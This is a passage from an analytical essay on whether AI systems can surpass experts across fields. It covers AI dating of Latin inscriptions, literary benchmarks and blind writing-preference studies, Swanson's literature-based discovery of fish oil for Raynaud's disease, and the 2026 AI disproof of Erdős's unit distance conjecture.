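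In the main experiment, 23 historians worked on 60 inscriptions, first alone and then with help from Aeneas. ZME Science's *Google's DeepMind builds AI that helps archaeologists piece together Roman writings* reports that they got 39% of the missing characters wrong alone and 21% wrong with the model's predictions. With help, they also did better than the model alone, so they must have contributed knowledge the model lacked. Eniscuola's *Artificial intelligence completes and reads Latin inscriptions* puts the historians' average dating error at 31 years, more than twice the model's.

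Aeneas therefore dates inscriptions better than the average expert in that group, but the depth condition requires it to beat the best one. The answers used for scoring are also partly human opinion. Researchers can test restorations by hiding letters that survive on the stone, but the "correct" dates are other historians' estimates. A model that gave an inscription's true date would score worse wherever those historians were wrong.

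The team also tried Aeneas on the *Res Gestae*, the emperor Augustus's account of his achievements, whose date scholars dispute. It gave a small probability peak at 10–1 BCE and a larger one at 10–20 CE, matching the two main theories. This describes the disagreement well but doesn't resolve it. A critic named Colavito, quoted by Whalen in The Debrief, considers Aeneas useful for suggesting lines of research and notes that its makers do not call its results definitive.

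### Interpretation

*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 236 questions about language and literature. Seven linguists, two philosophers and two literary scholars wrote the questions and an ideal answer to each, and six of them marked the responses from 0 to 2. Claude Fable 5 came first with 72.3% of the available marks, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 64.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59.9%.

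Many of the questions contain a trap. One quotes the speech in which Othello calls Desdemona "Excellent wretch!" and asks how it shows his jealous suspicions. He has none at that point, and "wretch" was a term of tenderness, so a good answer has to reject the premise. Another presents Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten in the style of a chatbot. All 17 models scored zero on it because none adequately explained how the new style turned the speech into a parody. GPT-5.6 Sol took the passage as a possible sign of suicidal thoughts and offered crisis advice.

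The models were better at logic than at literature. The average score was 48.1% for propositional logic and 35.1% for literary analysis, though small and half-trained models lower both averages. The three commercial models earned full credit on 73% of the marked skills in logic, compared with 53% in textual interpretation. When GPT-5.6 Sol marked a second set of answers, it gave the literary answers 84% for relevance but only 28% for covering the points in the ideal answer.

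Missing the expert's point is a failure on a trick question, but on an open question a model could have noticed something the expert overlooked, and the assessors were checking for the points the question's author considered necessary. Foster and colleagues also didn't give the questions to other scholars, so nobody knows whether a good Shakespearean would score above or below 72.3%. The assessors could also see which model had written each answer.

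Evidence on philosophy is thinner. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) tests how well models judge philosophical arguments that people have already rated. Newer and larger models generally did better, as they do in other areas, even though safety training might have made them reluctant to question accepted ideas. However, recognising a bad argument is much easier than producing an important new one. *From Text to Discovery* (2026) reviews older studies in which GPT-3 wrote philosophical texts comparable to those of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, although professionals detected differences.

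### Original work

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports the best experiment on literary writing. The researchers paid 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing $75 per passage to imitate famous authors in up to 450 words. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions and sample texts. For 30 of the 50 authors being imitated, they also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the author's complete works.

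The writers and 516 college-educated lay readers then compared pairs of passages without knowing which was the machine's. The writers never judged their own passages. Revista Bula's *ChatGPT aprendeu a imitar Haruki Murakami, Salman Rushdie e Kazuo Ishiguro* gives the estimated chance that a reader would choose GPT-4o's passage.

| Readers and question | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
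| Trained writers, better written | 19.3% | 57.8% |
| Trained writers, closer to the author's style | 32.0% | 74.1% |
| Lay readers, better written | 62.1% | 69.9% |
| Lay readers, closer to the author's style | 52.5% | 80.3% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which make the preferences look larger. If p is the chance of choosing the AI passage, the odds in its favour are p/(1 − p), and the odds in favour of the human passage are the inverse. Dividing one by the other gives

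(p / (1 − p))².

For p = 0.578 this is about 1.87, the published figure for trained writers judging quality. The writers chose the AI passage 58% of the time, although 1.87 sounds like a preference of nearly two to one.

AlphaZero's score against Stockfish was almost the same, but Stockfish was already stronger than any person. The human passages in this study, by contrast, were exercises in another author's style by talented writers early in their careers. One of them later objected that she had worked under time pressure and treated it as a paid task, although the study set no time limit. Kazuo Ishiguro was not asked to take part. In imitations of his work, readers chose the AI 94% of the time for style but only 49% for quality, and by definition no imitation can sound more like Ishiguro than his own writing does.

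The task also left out much of what authors do, because the instructions specified the content of each passage and a 450-word passage does not need a plot. However, these models are now very old, and newer ones may well write better without fine-tuning.

Literary prizes could be better evidence, because the judges read whole stories by writers who are trying to win, but recent results don't clearly show a machine beating human writers. Japan's Hoshi award allows AI, and Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* reports that 491 of the 2,107 entries in 2026 were partly AI-created, as were three of the four winners in the general division. But the top winner apparently used AI only to name a fictional disease. New Statesman's *Art against the machine* (2026) alleges that an AI-written story beat 7,806 rivals to a regional Commonwealth Short Story Prize, based on its style and a result from Pangram,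 a detection program. The organisers say that every shortlisted writer denied using AI. Pangram also flagged the winner of the 2026 Caine Prize, whose author denied using AI too. Fleming's *African writing award probe finds ‘no evidence’ winning story was AI generated* (2026) reports that the prize cleared him after interviews and an independent forensic analysis of his drafts.

### Whether blind preference is a fair test

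The case for blind comparison is that it applies one standard to people and machines and removes a known prejudice. Read's *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* notes that when passages carry labels, readers prefer whichever one is labelled human, even if a machine wrote it. Trained judges also agree with each other to a fair extent. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the writers in Chakrabarty's study scored 0.41 on quality before the AI was fine-tuned and 0.67 after. Lay readers scored 0.08 and 0.12, so their votes mostly reflect differences in taste. A *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages is therefore weak evidence about mastery.

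Read thinks such tests measure which text readers believe is human, because readers guess that first and then prefer the text they guessed. He infers this from a 2024 study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, in which people correctly judged whether a poem was by a human or an AI 46.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They could evidently tell the two kinds of poem apart, but they took the simple ones for human work and the difficult ones for machine-made nonsense. Read adds that developers train chatbots to win this same contest by asking people to pick the better of two answers and rewarding the model for producing the kind they pick.

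The experts' results support only part of this. Before fine-tuning, they disliked the passages that a detector rated most machine-like, and measured features such as clichés explained only about a quarter of the effect. Suspicion may explain some of the rest. But after fine-tuning, the detector caught only 3% of the AI passages. If the experts were only trying to pick the human passage, they should then have preferred the AI passage about half the time. They preferred it 58% of the time, so they were probably responding to the writing as well.

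A deeper objection is that a score misses what reading and writing are for. In *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?*, Zhi, Long and colleagues (2026) point out that a poem supports many reasonable readings and that much of the value lies in working one out. They had 400 people interpret three poems with no help, one AI interpretation, or three AI interpretations. Seeing one interpretation improved people's analyses and their enjoyment of the poems, while seeing three improved only the analyses. People who relied heavily on the AI wrote better analyses but enjoyed the poems less, although this comparison was not randomised. *When AI vies for literary glory* (2026), an editorial in The Indian Express, similarly argues that writers' work comes out of experience and daily labour.

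Defenders of blind tests can answer that these are good reasons for people to keep reading and writing, but not evidence that a machine's interpretation is worse. Classicists never lived in ancient Rome, yet some of them are the best readers of Roman poetry.

The appeal to a community of readers is harder to answer. Critics judge an interpretation by arguing with it, teaching it and trying it on other works, often for decades. A commenter on Read's essay recalls that in the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave Cambridge students poems without the authors' names, and they tended to prefer the mediocre ones and dismiss the difficult ones as incoherent. Because the judges were students, the episode could equally support using better judges. But expert panels make mistakes too, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Fall of Award-Winning Literature* suggests that AI could win prizes without first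 becoming a great writer if the judges lack taste.

The community standard is the better account of mastery, and machines could meet it. If Shakespeare scholars adopted a machine's reading of *Hamlet* and were still using it twenty years later, that would be strong evidence of mastery. A blind comparison can show sooner that the reading deserves their attention.

### What a fair test would require

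A test of recall should compare the machine with specialists who have their reference books, since that is how historians work. A test of recovery could follow the design of the protein-structure prediction contest that AlphaFold won. Systems and historians would both register their restorations of broken inscriptions, which could be checked when excavators occasionally found a missing piece.

Testing for superhuman skill in interpretation requires comparing the machine with the best human interpreters, using several independent judges who must justify their marks with evidence from the text. *From annotation to reasoning* (2026) proposes open-ended assignments, developed with literary scholars, in which even unanticipated interpretations are assessed against the text and the task. Some assignments should also supply a later scene that challenges the machine's first reading, to test whether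 it revises that reading.

Keeping the judges blind will be difficult. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) finds that Claude Fable 5.2 can often tell from a single text whether AI wrote it, and sometimes which person did, so an AI judge would often not be blind. An editor could rewrite all the critical essays in one neutral style before judging, but this would ruin a poem or a novel, because its style is part of what the judges have to assess. Judges must also compare original work with complete books by the best living writers, and wait long enough to see which ones people go back to.

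### If the definition left out the humanities

Friedman's 2024 list has seven scientific, medical and mathematical fields, plus Shakespeare and art history. If a future machine had a 95% chance of surpassing everyone in each of the seven and a 50% chance in each of the other two, and the results were independent, its chance of meeting the breadth condition would be about 17%. Without the two humanities fields, the chance would be about 70%. The 50% is only an illustration, but any real doubt about the humanities would sharply lower the overall chance.

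Leaving out the humanities would also make the forecast easier to check. Researchers could in principle compare a machine with the best chemist by a given year, whereas judging its Shakespeare criticism might take a generation. But the machine would no longer be much of a polymath in the ordinary sense. The number of pairs of fields in which it could look for connections would fall from 36 to 21, and none would link a science to an art. A compromise would keep the parts of the humanities that can be checked, such as dating inscriptions and restoring texts, and make no claim about interpretation or art.

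## Fish oil and Raynaud's disease: finding links between separate literatures

The cross-domain condition requires true and useful connections between fields that people had missed. The best-known example dates from 1986, when Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow in the cold and cut off the blood. He did no experiments. Two groups of researchers who did not cite each other had each published half of his argument.

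### How Swanson found the link

Swanson started from the disease. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later discovery tool, describes how a search for articles on Raynaud's turned up a few reports that patients' blood was unusually viscous and their red blood cells unusually stiff. Swanson then searched the literature on these blood properties, excluding articles with Raynaud's in the title, and found that dietary fish oil makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. If thick blood contributes to Raynaud's, fish oil might relieve the disease.

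Swanson (1987), in *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, compared 25 articles on what fish oil does to blood with 34 on how similar changes might help Raynaud's patients. The two groups of articles did not cite each other. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, call two literatures "noninteractive" if neither cites the other and no other article cites both. This separation is good evidence that almost nobody had read both literatures, but some doctor may have thought that fish oil could help Raynaud's patients and never published the idea. Swanson and Smalheiser accept this because they study the public record, not what people privately know. Anyone judging a machine's discoveries also has to judge them against the public record.

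The general method is called A-B-C. If one literature links A (fish oil) to B (blood viscosity) and another links B to C (Raynaud's), A may affect C. This inference can be wrong, so it is only a reason to investigate. For instance, exercise raises the heart rate, and a high heart rate is associated with heart disease, but exercise protects the heart.

Researchers can use the method in two ways. In open discovery, the researcher starts from one end, such as a disease, and looks for both the intermediate step and the other end. In closed discovery, the researcher already suspects that A and C are connected and looks only for the intermediate steps between them.

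Noticing the right B is the hard part, so Swanson and Neil Smalheiser wrote a program, Arrowsmith, to help. The user picks two sets of articles from MEDLINE, a medical database that held about 8 million records in 1996. Arrowsmith removes about 5,000 uninformative words, lists the remaining words that appear in titles from both sets, and displays the matching titles together. A person with medical knowledge must then decide which shared words point to a real argument.

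By 1996 Swanson and Smalheiser had published seven examples. In one, they warned that the drug indomethacin could make Alzheimer's patients' thinking worse. They inferred this from an indirect link, whereas direct evidence suggested that the drug might protect people against the disease.

All seven examples connect one part of biomedicine to another. They show that specialists miss links even between neighbouring subjects, but these links span a much narrower range than Friedman's patterns across physics, medicine and Shakespeare.

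### What the clinical trials found

Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College compared fish oil with olive oil in 32 people with Raynaud's. Patients took 12 capsules a day of one of the oils, without knowing which. The researchers cooled the patients' hands and timed how long blood took to stop flowing in a finger. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports that the median time in the fish-oil group rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks.

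The benefit appeared only in primary Raynaud's, which occurs without an underlying disease. In 5 of 11 such patients on fish oil, the researchers could no longer trigger an attack at the 6- or 12-week visit, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. The published p-value is 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 5% of the time. But Fisher's exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives about 12%, even when it counts only differences in favour of fish oil.

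Swanson (1989) presented the trial as support for his method in a journal letter, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*. The trial does support the method, but few researchers followed it up. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, found only five papers on fish oil and Raynaud's. Three were about text mining, and the fourth was the 1989 Albany trial. The fifth found no significant effect in patients whose Raynaud's was part of another disease, which agrees with the Albany result for these secondary cases. Wren calls the Albany trial "proof", which is too strong a word for a trial of 32 patients.

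Swanson's second example, from 1988, has had much more testing. He found eleven indirect connections between magnesium deficiency and migraine. One involved spreading depression, a wave of reduced activity that crosses the brain's surface. Magnesium can inhibit these waves, which may play a part in migraine.

Two trials published in 1996 had conflicting results. In *Prophylaxis of migraine with oral magnesium*, 81 patients took either 600 milligrams of magnesium a day or a placebo. By the last four weeks of treatment, attacks had fallen by 41.6% in the magnesium group and 15.8% in the placebo group. *Magnesium in the prophylaxis of migraine* describes a trial of a slightly lower dose in a different compound. The researchers stopped it after 69 patients because 10 in each group had improved by the required amount.

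*Magnesium in Migraine Prophylaxis* (2017) reviewed five trials and rated magnesium "possibly effective". A later review, *Magnesium and Migraine*, found some favourable results in seven of eight prevention trials. That is an easy standard to meet, since a trial that measures many outcomes will often show an improvement in at least one. Still, magnesium is now a reasonable treatment to try, and Swanson identified it by reading published research.

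### How researchers evaluate such methods

Computer scientists have built many successors to Arrowsmith, in a field called literature-based discovery. The most common test is whether a program can rediscover Swanson's links from articles published before he found them. *Toward discovery support systems* (Gordon and Lindsay, 1996) replicated the fish-oil discovery and developed computer-based searches to find others.

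This test is weak because researchers already know the answer and can adjust the program until it appears. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* (Thilakaratne, Falkner and Atapattu, 2019) notes that Arrowsmith reproduced some of the famous discoveries but missed the links in another, between the amino acid arginine and the hormone somatomedin C.

Time-slicing is more objective. The researcher picks a cut-off year, runs the program on earlier articles, and checks whether the pairs of terms it proposes start to appear together in later ones. This works for hundreds of starting points and allows fair comparisons between programs. But a pair counts as a success even if the later article reports that the two terms are unrelated, and a good idea that nobody pursued counts as a mistake. For example, if a program had proposed fish oil for Raynaud's in 1980, the proposal would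 have counted as a mistake when checked against the literature up to 1985.

Some teams instead ask experts to judge the suggestions, but usually only one or two, who may disagree with other experts. Laboratory and clinical tests give the strongest evidence, but they are so expensive that researchers test only the most promising suggestions. If one of those succeeds, researchers still learn little about how many of the others are false.

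### Why people miss the links

The economist Benjamin Jones describes a "burden of knowledge". As a field accumulates results, newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute, so they study for longer or specialise more narrowly, and they rely more on teams. If reaching the frontier of a field once took four years and now takes eight, someone who starts at 18 and masters two fields in turn would once have finished at 26 and would now finish at 34.

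Swanson and Smalheiser write that when a speciality grows too large to follow, it splits into parts small enough for their members to read. The number of specialities therefore grows, and the number of possible combinations of them grows much faster. They suggest that the real "information explosion" may be in unnoticed connections more than in the number of articles.

Hanson's formula for this growth is N(N−1)/2 pairs for N fields. His essay on the blog Overcoming Bias also suggests a psychological reason for the neglect. People whose intuitions work well enough in some area of life find it hard to believe that experts know much more about it, so they never check.

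Hanson proposes using language models to study the neglected pairs. A model would look for conflicts between its information on two distant fields, replace the conflicting views with more consistent ones, and repeat the process. Swanson's method looks for chains rather than contradictions. Contradictions may be easier to spot, but the model still has to work out which field is wrong. Hanson acknowledges that models may not yet reason well enough for this, but thinks it is worth trying.

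### Why counting pairs is not enough

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 pairs of fields contains a real discovery, and that a checker approves all of those pairs but also wrongly approves 1% of the rest.

| Fields | Pairs | Real discoveries | False ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.0045 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 50 | 5,000 |

With 1,000 fields, about 50 real links sit among about 5,000 false ones, so only 1% of the approved links are real. Adding fields does not improve this share. If p is the proportion of pairs with a real discovery, s the chance that the checker approves a real one, and e the chance that it approves a false one, the share of approved links that are real is

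ps / (ps + (1 − p)e).

The formula does not include the number of fields. If testing one link costs $10,000, testing all the approved links costs about $50 million, or $1 million per real discovery. That might be a bargain in medicine, but few laboratories could afford it.

For half of the approved links to be real, a better checker would have to lower e from 1% to about 0.01%. Two independent checks that each approve 1% of false links would achieve this, but two copies of the same model are unlikely to be independent. If the second copy approves half of the false links that the first approved, 2,500 false links remain.

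These rates are invented, but Wren's study shows that the problem is real. The program read 12.9 million MEDLINE records and recorded which of 112,805 diseases, drugs, genes and other objects appeared together. It found about 10.9 million direct associations, only 0.17% of all possible pairs. But terms such as "blood", which appeared in 17.5% of the records, connect to almost everything, so most objects are within two steps of each other and an A-B-C chain by itself means very little.

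Longer chains make this worse. Small and Garfield (1989), in a letter printed alongside Swanson's, suggested looking for links through two intermediate concepts. If every concept has 100 associations, there are 10,000 two-step paths from any starting point and a million three-step paths. Someone has to sort through all of these, though Small and Garfield thought the extra variety might be a good thing.

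Wren tried to rank the candidates by how informative each association is:

M(A, B) = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)).

If two terms each appear in 10% of records, they would appear together in 1% by chance, and M would be 1. If they actually appear together in 5%, M is 5. For an indirect link between A and C, Wren took the lower of M(A, B) and M(B, C) for each shared B and averaged the results. Wren used the lower value because an indirect link is no stronger than the weaker of its two parts.

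Fish oil came 1,512th on the list for Raynaud's by Wren's score and 1,025th by a simple count of shared terms. Magnesium came 458th and 166th for migraine. These are high positions among so many objects, and the lists also included associations researchers already knew. Even so, a doctor working down the list for Raynaud's would have had to consider more than a thousand entries before reaching fish oil.

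In an essay for the OECD, Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues also point out that the more surprising a hypothesis is, the less likely it is to be true. For example, if one steroid helps patients with COVID-19, a similar steroid probably does too, but that hypothesis is obvious. Smalheiser and colleagues count roughly 25 specific hypotheses published by the main research groups, some of which experiments have confirmed, and acknowledge that biomedical researchers make little use of the tools.

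### Dwarkesh Patel's question

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why language models had not done what Swanson did. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* quotes him asking a scientist in an interview why models that had memorised almost all of human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice, for example, that two things cause the same symptom and that this suggests a cure.

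An AI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in geometry in 2026, so the premise no longer holds. But the question is still useful for understanding why such results took so long.

One answer is that nobody had asked the models to look for such links. The post on Marginal Revolution says its author gave this answer as a quip in 2023 but was less sure by February 2025. Swanson's experience gives the idea some support, because he found the link between fish oil and Raynaud's by looking for it. His experience also suggests that a model's good ideas could easily go unnoticed, since even a published hypothesis with a favourable trial attracted almost no further research.

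The essayist Gwern Branwen gives two other answers in *LLM Daydreaming*. The first is that a model's parameters are frozen after training, so it cannot learn from its own work. Gwern compares such a model to a person with amnesia who cannot form new memories, and knows of no such person who has produced a major new idea. Models can now partly make up for this by keeping notes or preserving their reasoning during a long task, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

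Gwern's second answer is that models think only when someone gives them a task. People's minds keep working in the background, and ideas sometimes come to them about things they have not considered for years. Gwern proposes an artificial version:

1. A program picks two items at random from a store of facts and ideas.
2. A model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious.
3. A second model, the critic, scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
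4. The program adds the best results to the store, where they can form new pairs.

The last step keeps the process going, because adding one item to a store of 1,000 creates 1,000 new pairs. It also means the program rarely needs to try three items at once, since it can combine two first and pair the result with the third later.

Nearly all the pairs will be useless, so the process is expensive. Gwern guesses that the background work might use up to 20 times as much computing as ordinary use, but also mentions a task costing 100 times as much, so the estimate is very rough. Few users would pay that much for an occasional insight. Gwern expects companies to run such systems mainly to produce training data for cheaper models, and adds that competitors could not copy the insights by questioning those models, because they would not know what to ask.

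However, filtering out false ideas may be a bigger obstacle than the cost of generating them. Wren's 112,805 objects form about 6.4 billion pairs. At a tenth of a cent per pair, a model could process them all for $6.4 million, which a large AI company could afford. If the critic wrongly approved 1% of the pairs, about 64 million false ideas would get through. None of the critic's three scores measures whether an idea is true, and a false medical hypothesis can be novel, coherent and potentially useful. Gwern recognises part of the problem and asks whether ideas need outside review before they enter the store, since the search tends to find ideas that the critic overrates.

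The proposal should therefore work best where checking is easy and reliable. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof, but not whether a food prevents a disease.

### Experiments with language models

*A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) reviewed more than 50 systems that automate parts of research. Most were good at only two or three of the six stages from reading the literature to writing a paper. Many were built for a single science, such as chemistry or biology, and did not generalise well to others.

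BioSage is one of the few systems designed to work across fields. It combines a language model with a library of 585,902 papers and several specialised agents (Volkova, Bautista and colleagues, *Cross-Disciplinary Knowledge Retrieval and Synthesis*, 2025). One kind of agent finds relevant papers, another translates between the technical vocabularies of different fields, and a third combines the results. BioSage outperformed the same language models working alone or with a simple search by 13% to 21%.

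The tests used questions with known answers. For the cross-disciplinary test, Volkova and colleagues had a language model write 116 questions from papers on biology and AI. One question was which deep learning models deal with tightly packed nuclei in images of cells. Answering it requires knowledge of both fields, but somebody had already made the connection and published it. The team also mainly evaluated the agents that find papers, because the others were still prototypes. The results show that BioSage can help a researcher read across fields, which would have saved Swanson a lot of time, but they don't show that it can make a discovery.

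Researchers have tested hypotheses from Google's AI co-scientist in the laboratory. The system uses several agents based on the Gemini 2.0 model, which propose hypotheses and improve them through a tournament. Volkova and colleagues report that some existing drugs it suggested for cancer inhibited tumour cells in laboratory dishes, and that treatments it suggested for liver fibrosis also showed activity against the disease. These results are stronger evidence than any benchmark score, but a drug that works in a dish often fails in patients. Volkova and colleagues also class the system as working within a single domain.

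OpenAI's protein-design experiments also included laboratory tests, but scientists had chosen the targets beforehand, so GPT-6.2 had to solve a known problem rather than discover a connection between two subjects. To test the cross-domain condition directly, researchers could ask a model for links between distant fields, record every suggestion, and test a random sample in the laboratory along with the suggestions they found most promising. They could use the random sample to estimate how often the model's suggestions are wrong.

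## The 2026 disproof of the unit distance conjecture

In May 2026, a general-purpose OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in plane geometry using methods from algebraic number theory. Dwarkesh Patel had asked for a single discovery that a language model had made by connecting things it knew, and this result is one. Whether it also meets the cross-domain condition depends on how far apart the two fields already were, and judging that requires understanding some of the mathematics.

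### How often one distance can occur

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. With three points the answer is three, because they can form an equilateral triangle. With four it is five, because they can form two equilateral triangles that share a side. Nobody has a formula for large n, so mathematicians study how fast the maximum grows.

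A row of n points spaced one unit apart has n − 1 pairs exactly one unit apart, as OpenAI (2026) points out, and a square grid has about 2n. A grid can have more if the unit is longer than the gap between neighbouring points. For example, a knight in the middle of a chessboard can reach eight squares, all at a distance of √5, because 1² + 2² = 5. If the grid shrinks until that distance equals one unit, every point away from the edge is one unit from eight others, which makes about 4n pairs.

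If signs and order count, 5 is a sum of two squares in eight ways, 65 in 16 (from 1² + 8² and 4² + 7²), and 1,105 in 32.

| Squared distance | Prime factors | Points at that distance | Distance in grid steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 2.2 |
| 65 | 5 × 13 | 16 | 8.1 |
| 1,105 | 5 × 13 × 17 | 32 | 33.2 |
| 32,045 | 5 × 13 × 17 × 29 | 64 | 179.0 |

Each extra prime doubles the number of points at the chosen distance, but it also lengthens the distance, so the grid has to grow or too many of those points fall outside it. To keep the same proportions, the grid needs 13 times as many points for the first doubling in the table, 17 times as many for the next and 29 times as many for the one after that. Erdős worked out that the best choice of distance gives about

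n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant. The extra exponent, c/log log n, shrinks towards zero as n grows, though extremely slowly. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. For any fixed δ above zero, however small, the maximum would eventually fall below n^(1+δ).

Erdős also proved an upper limit of order n^(3/2), using the fact that two circles of the same size cross at most twice. Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter lowered it to order n^(4/3) in 1984, and nobody has improved the exponent since. For a million points, a well-scaled grid gives roughly 25 million pairs, while the upper limit is 100 million, up to a constant factor.

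### Why each prime doubles the count

Mathematicians can treat the grid point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. When a and b are whole numbers, these are called Gaussian integers. Some primes split into two factors in this system. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor of 13 gives a point at distance √65 from the centre, and the choice of factor decides which point:

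(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i
(2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i.

Each additional prime of this kind adds another choice between two factors, so t different primes give 4 · 2^t points in all. The same formula appears near the start of OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*. Erdős's record therefore already depended on number theory, although the question is only about points and distances.

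### Replacing the grid with larger number systems

The Gaussian integers belong to a number field. A number field consists of the ordinary fractions, some new numbers such as i or √5, and everything that addition, subtraction, multiplication and division can make from them. Its degree is how many ordinary fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers. The field of numbers a + bi has degree two, and other fields can have arbitrarily large degree.

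A single prime can split into many factors in a field of high degree. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified proof that uses only the prime 101, which splits into f pairs of factors in a field of degree 2f. Using up to k factors from each pair gives (k + 1)^f combinations. These supply steps of length 1 from one point to another, and their number grows exponentially with f even though the prime stays the same. (The model's own proof used many primes. Will Sawin, a number theorist at Princeton, saw that one was enough.)

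The whole numbers of such a field form a regular lattice in a space of 2f dimensions. The construction takes all the lattice points in a bounded region and keeps only two coordinates of each, to give a set of points in the plane. The fields are CM fields, in which a number of length 1 in the plane also has length 1 in each of the other planes that make up the larger space. A unit step therefore moves a point only a short way in every direction, and enough steps stay inside the region.

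Two problems could cancel the gain. First, a combination of factors may not correspond to an actual number, because numbers in these fields often fail to factor uniquely. Mathematicians sort the combinations into h classes, where h is the class number. Some class must contain at least (k + 1)^f / h combinations, and comparing each of them with one fixed member of the class yields a different number of length 1. Second, the lattice may become very sparse as the degree rises.

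The construction needs an endless sequence of fields in which both costs stay under control. Number theorists already had such sequences, called infinite class field towers, where each field extends the one before. A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich guarantees that a tower never ends if

r ≤ d²/4.

Here d is the number of basic symmetries that generate all the others, and r is the number of independent equations between them. Alon and colleagues build a tower from the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, with d = 5 and r at most 6. The tower is infinite because r is less than d²/4, which is 6.25. Both losses then grow no faster than some constant raised to the power f, and a large enough k outgrows them.

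### What an exponent of 1.014 means

OpenAI's proof showed that n^(1+δ) pairs are possible for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of n, but did not give a value for δ. The simplified proof gives a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. In *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, Sawin (2026) tightened every step and raised δ to 0.014.

The size of δ comes from a race between two exponentials. If each extra dimension multiplies the number of points by A and the number of pairs per point by B, then

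δ = log B / log A.

In Sawin's construction, A is at most about 10¹¹⁹ and B is at least about 49, so δ is about 3.88/275, or 0.014. The number of pairs per point then grows like n^0.014, so each doubling of n increases it by about 1% (2^0.014 ≈ 1.01). The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* credits this description to Sawin. The number of pairs per point doubles after about 71 doublings of n. With Erdős's grid, the gain from each doubling eventually drops below 1% and keeps falling towards zero.

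The improvement has no practical use, because it appears only for extremely large sets. ScienceAlert's reported figure of around 10^2,000,000 points looks far too low. At that size, the formula for the grid still gives an extra exponent of about 0.045, more than three times Sawin's 0.014. It drops to 0.014 only when n has something like 10²¹ digits. The improvement could begin at a smaller n, because 0.014 is only the minimum Sawin could guarantee.

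Others raised the exponent within days. *Erdős unit distance exponent*, an online table of the known bounds, lists 1.0358 by 25 May, from an argument that a contributor named Naslund worked out partly with ChatGPT. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (Emmerich, 2026) describes a program that reproduced Sawin's parameters and then found better ones. Sawin also proved that this general method cannot raise the exponent past about 1.243. The true exponent is still unknown, but it lies between the best known lower bound and 4/3.

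### How the model found the proof and who checked it

OpenAI was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems that included this one. It had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem. At OpenAI, Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof. They then consulted Daniel Litt and other outside mathematicians who knew about class field towers, and who soon agreed that the proof was correct. Litt and eight others, including Sawin, Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom and the Fields medallist Tim Gowers, wrote the paper with the simplified proof and added their comments.

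OpenAI's published summary of the model's reasoning begins with many failed attempts. One was to take d unit steps in different directions and plot the sum of every subset of them. This gives n = 2^d points, each at unit distance from d others, or about ½n log₂ n pairs, which is fewer than the grid gives. The model also tried roots of unity, geometry over finite number systems, and several ways to prove the conjecture. Eventually it noted that the best arrangements can always have algebraic coordinates, though perhaps of enormous degree, and that this high degree might be a source of counterexamples. The summary is a rewritten version of the reasoning, so it is better evidence of the model's general approach than of its exact steps. Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians, comments that most of the reasoning went into looking for a counterexample, and that the model worked methodically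 once it reached the crucial idea.

### Why people had missed it

Mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades. Alon thinks everyone in combinatorial geometry had considered it. But Erdős always believed the conjecture, and most people tried to prove it. Gowers had thought about the problem a little and never considered trying to disprove the conjecture.

Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, lists what a person would have needed to find the counterexample. A good mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove the conjecture, believe that other number fields were worth exploring, and know enough about class field towers to see that suitable ones exist. Few people would have met all four requirements.

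Even someone who tried other number fields would probably have given up. The natural approach is to fix one field and take larger and larger regions of it, as Erdős did with the grid. Sawin shows that this only reproduces Erdős's bound, whichever field is used, so nothing suggests that the choice of field matters. The model instead kept the size of the region fixed and raised the field's degree. Jacob Tsimerman, who had once looked for a counterexample in fields of limited degree, had thought of letting the degree rise but found the idea "very scary", because there are so many ways to set it up and most of them fail.

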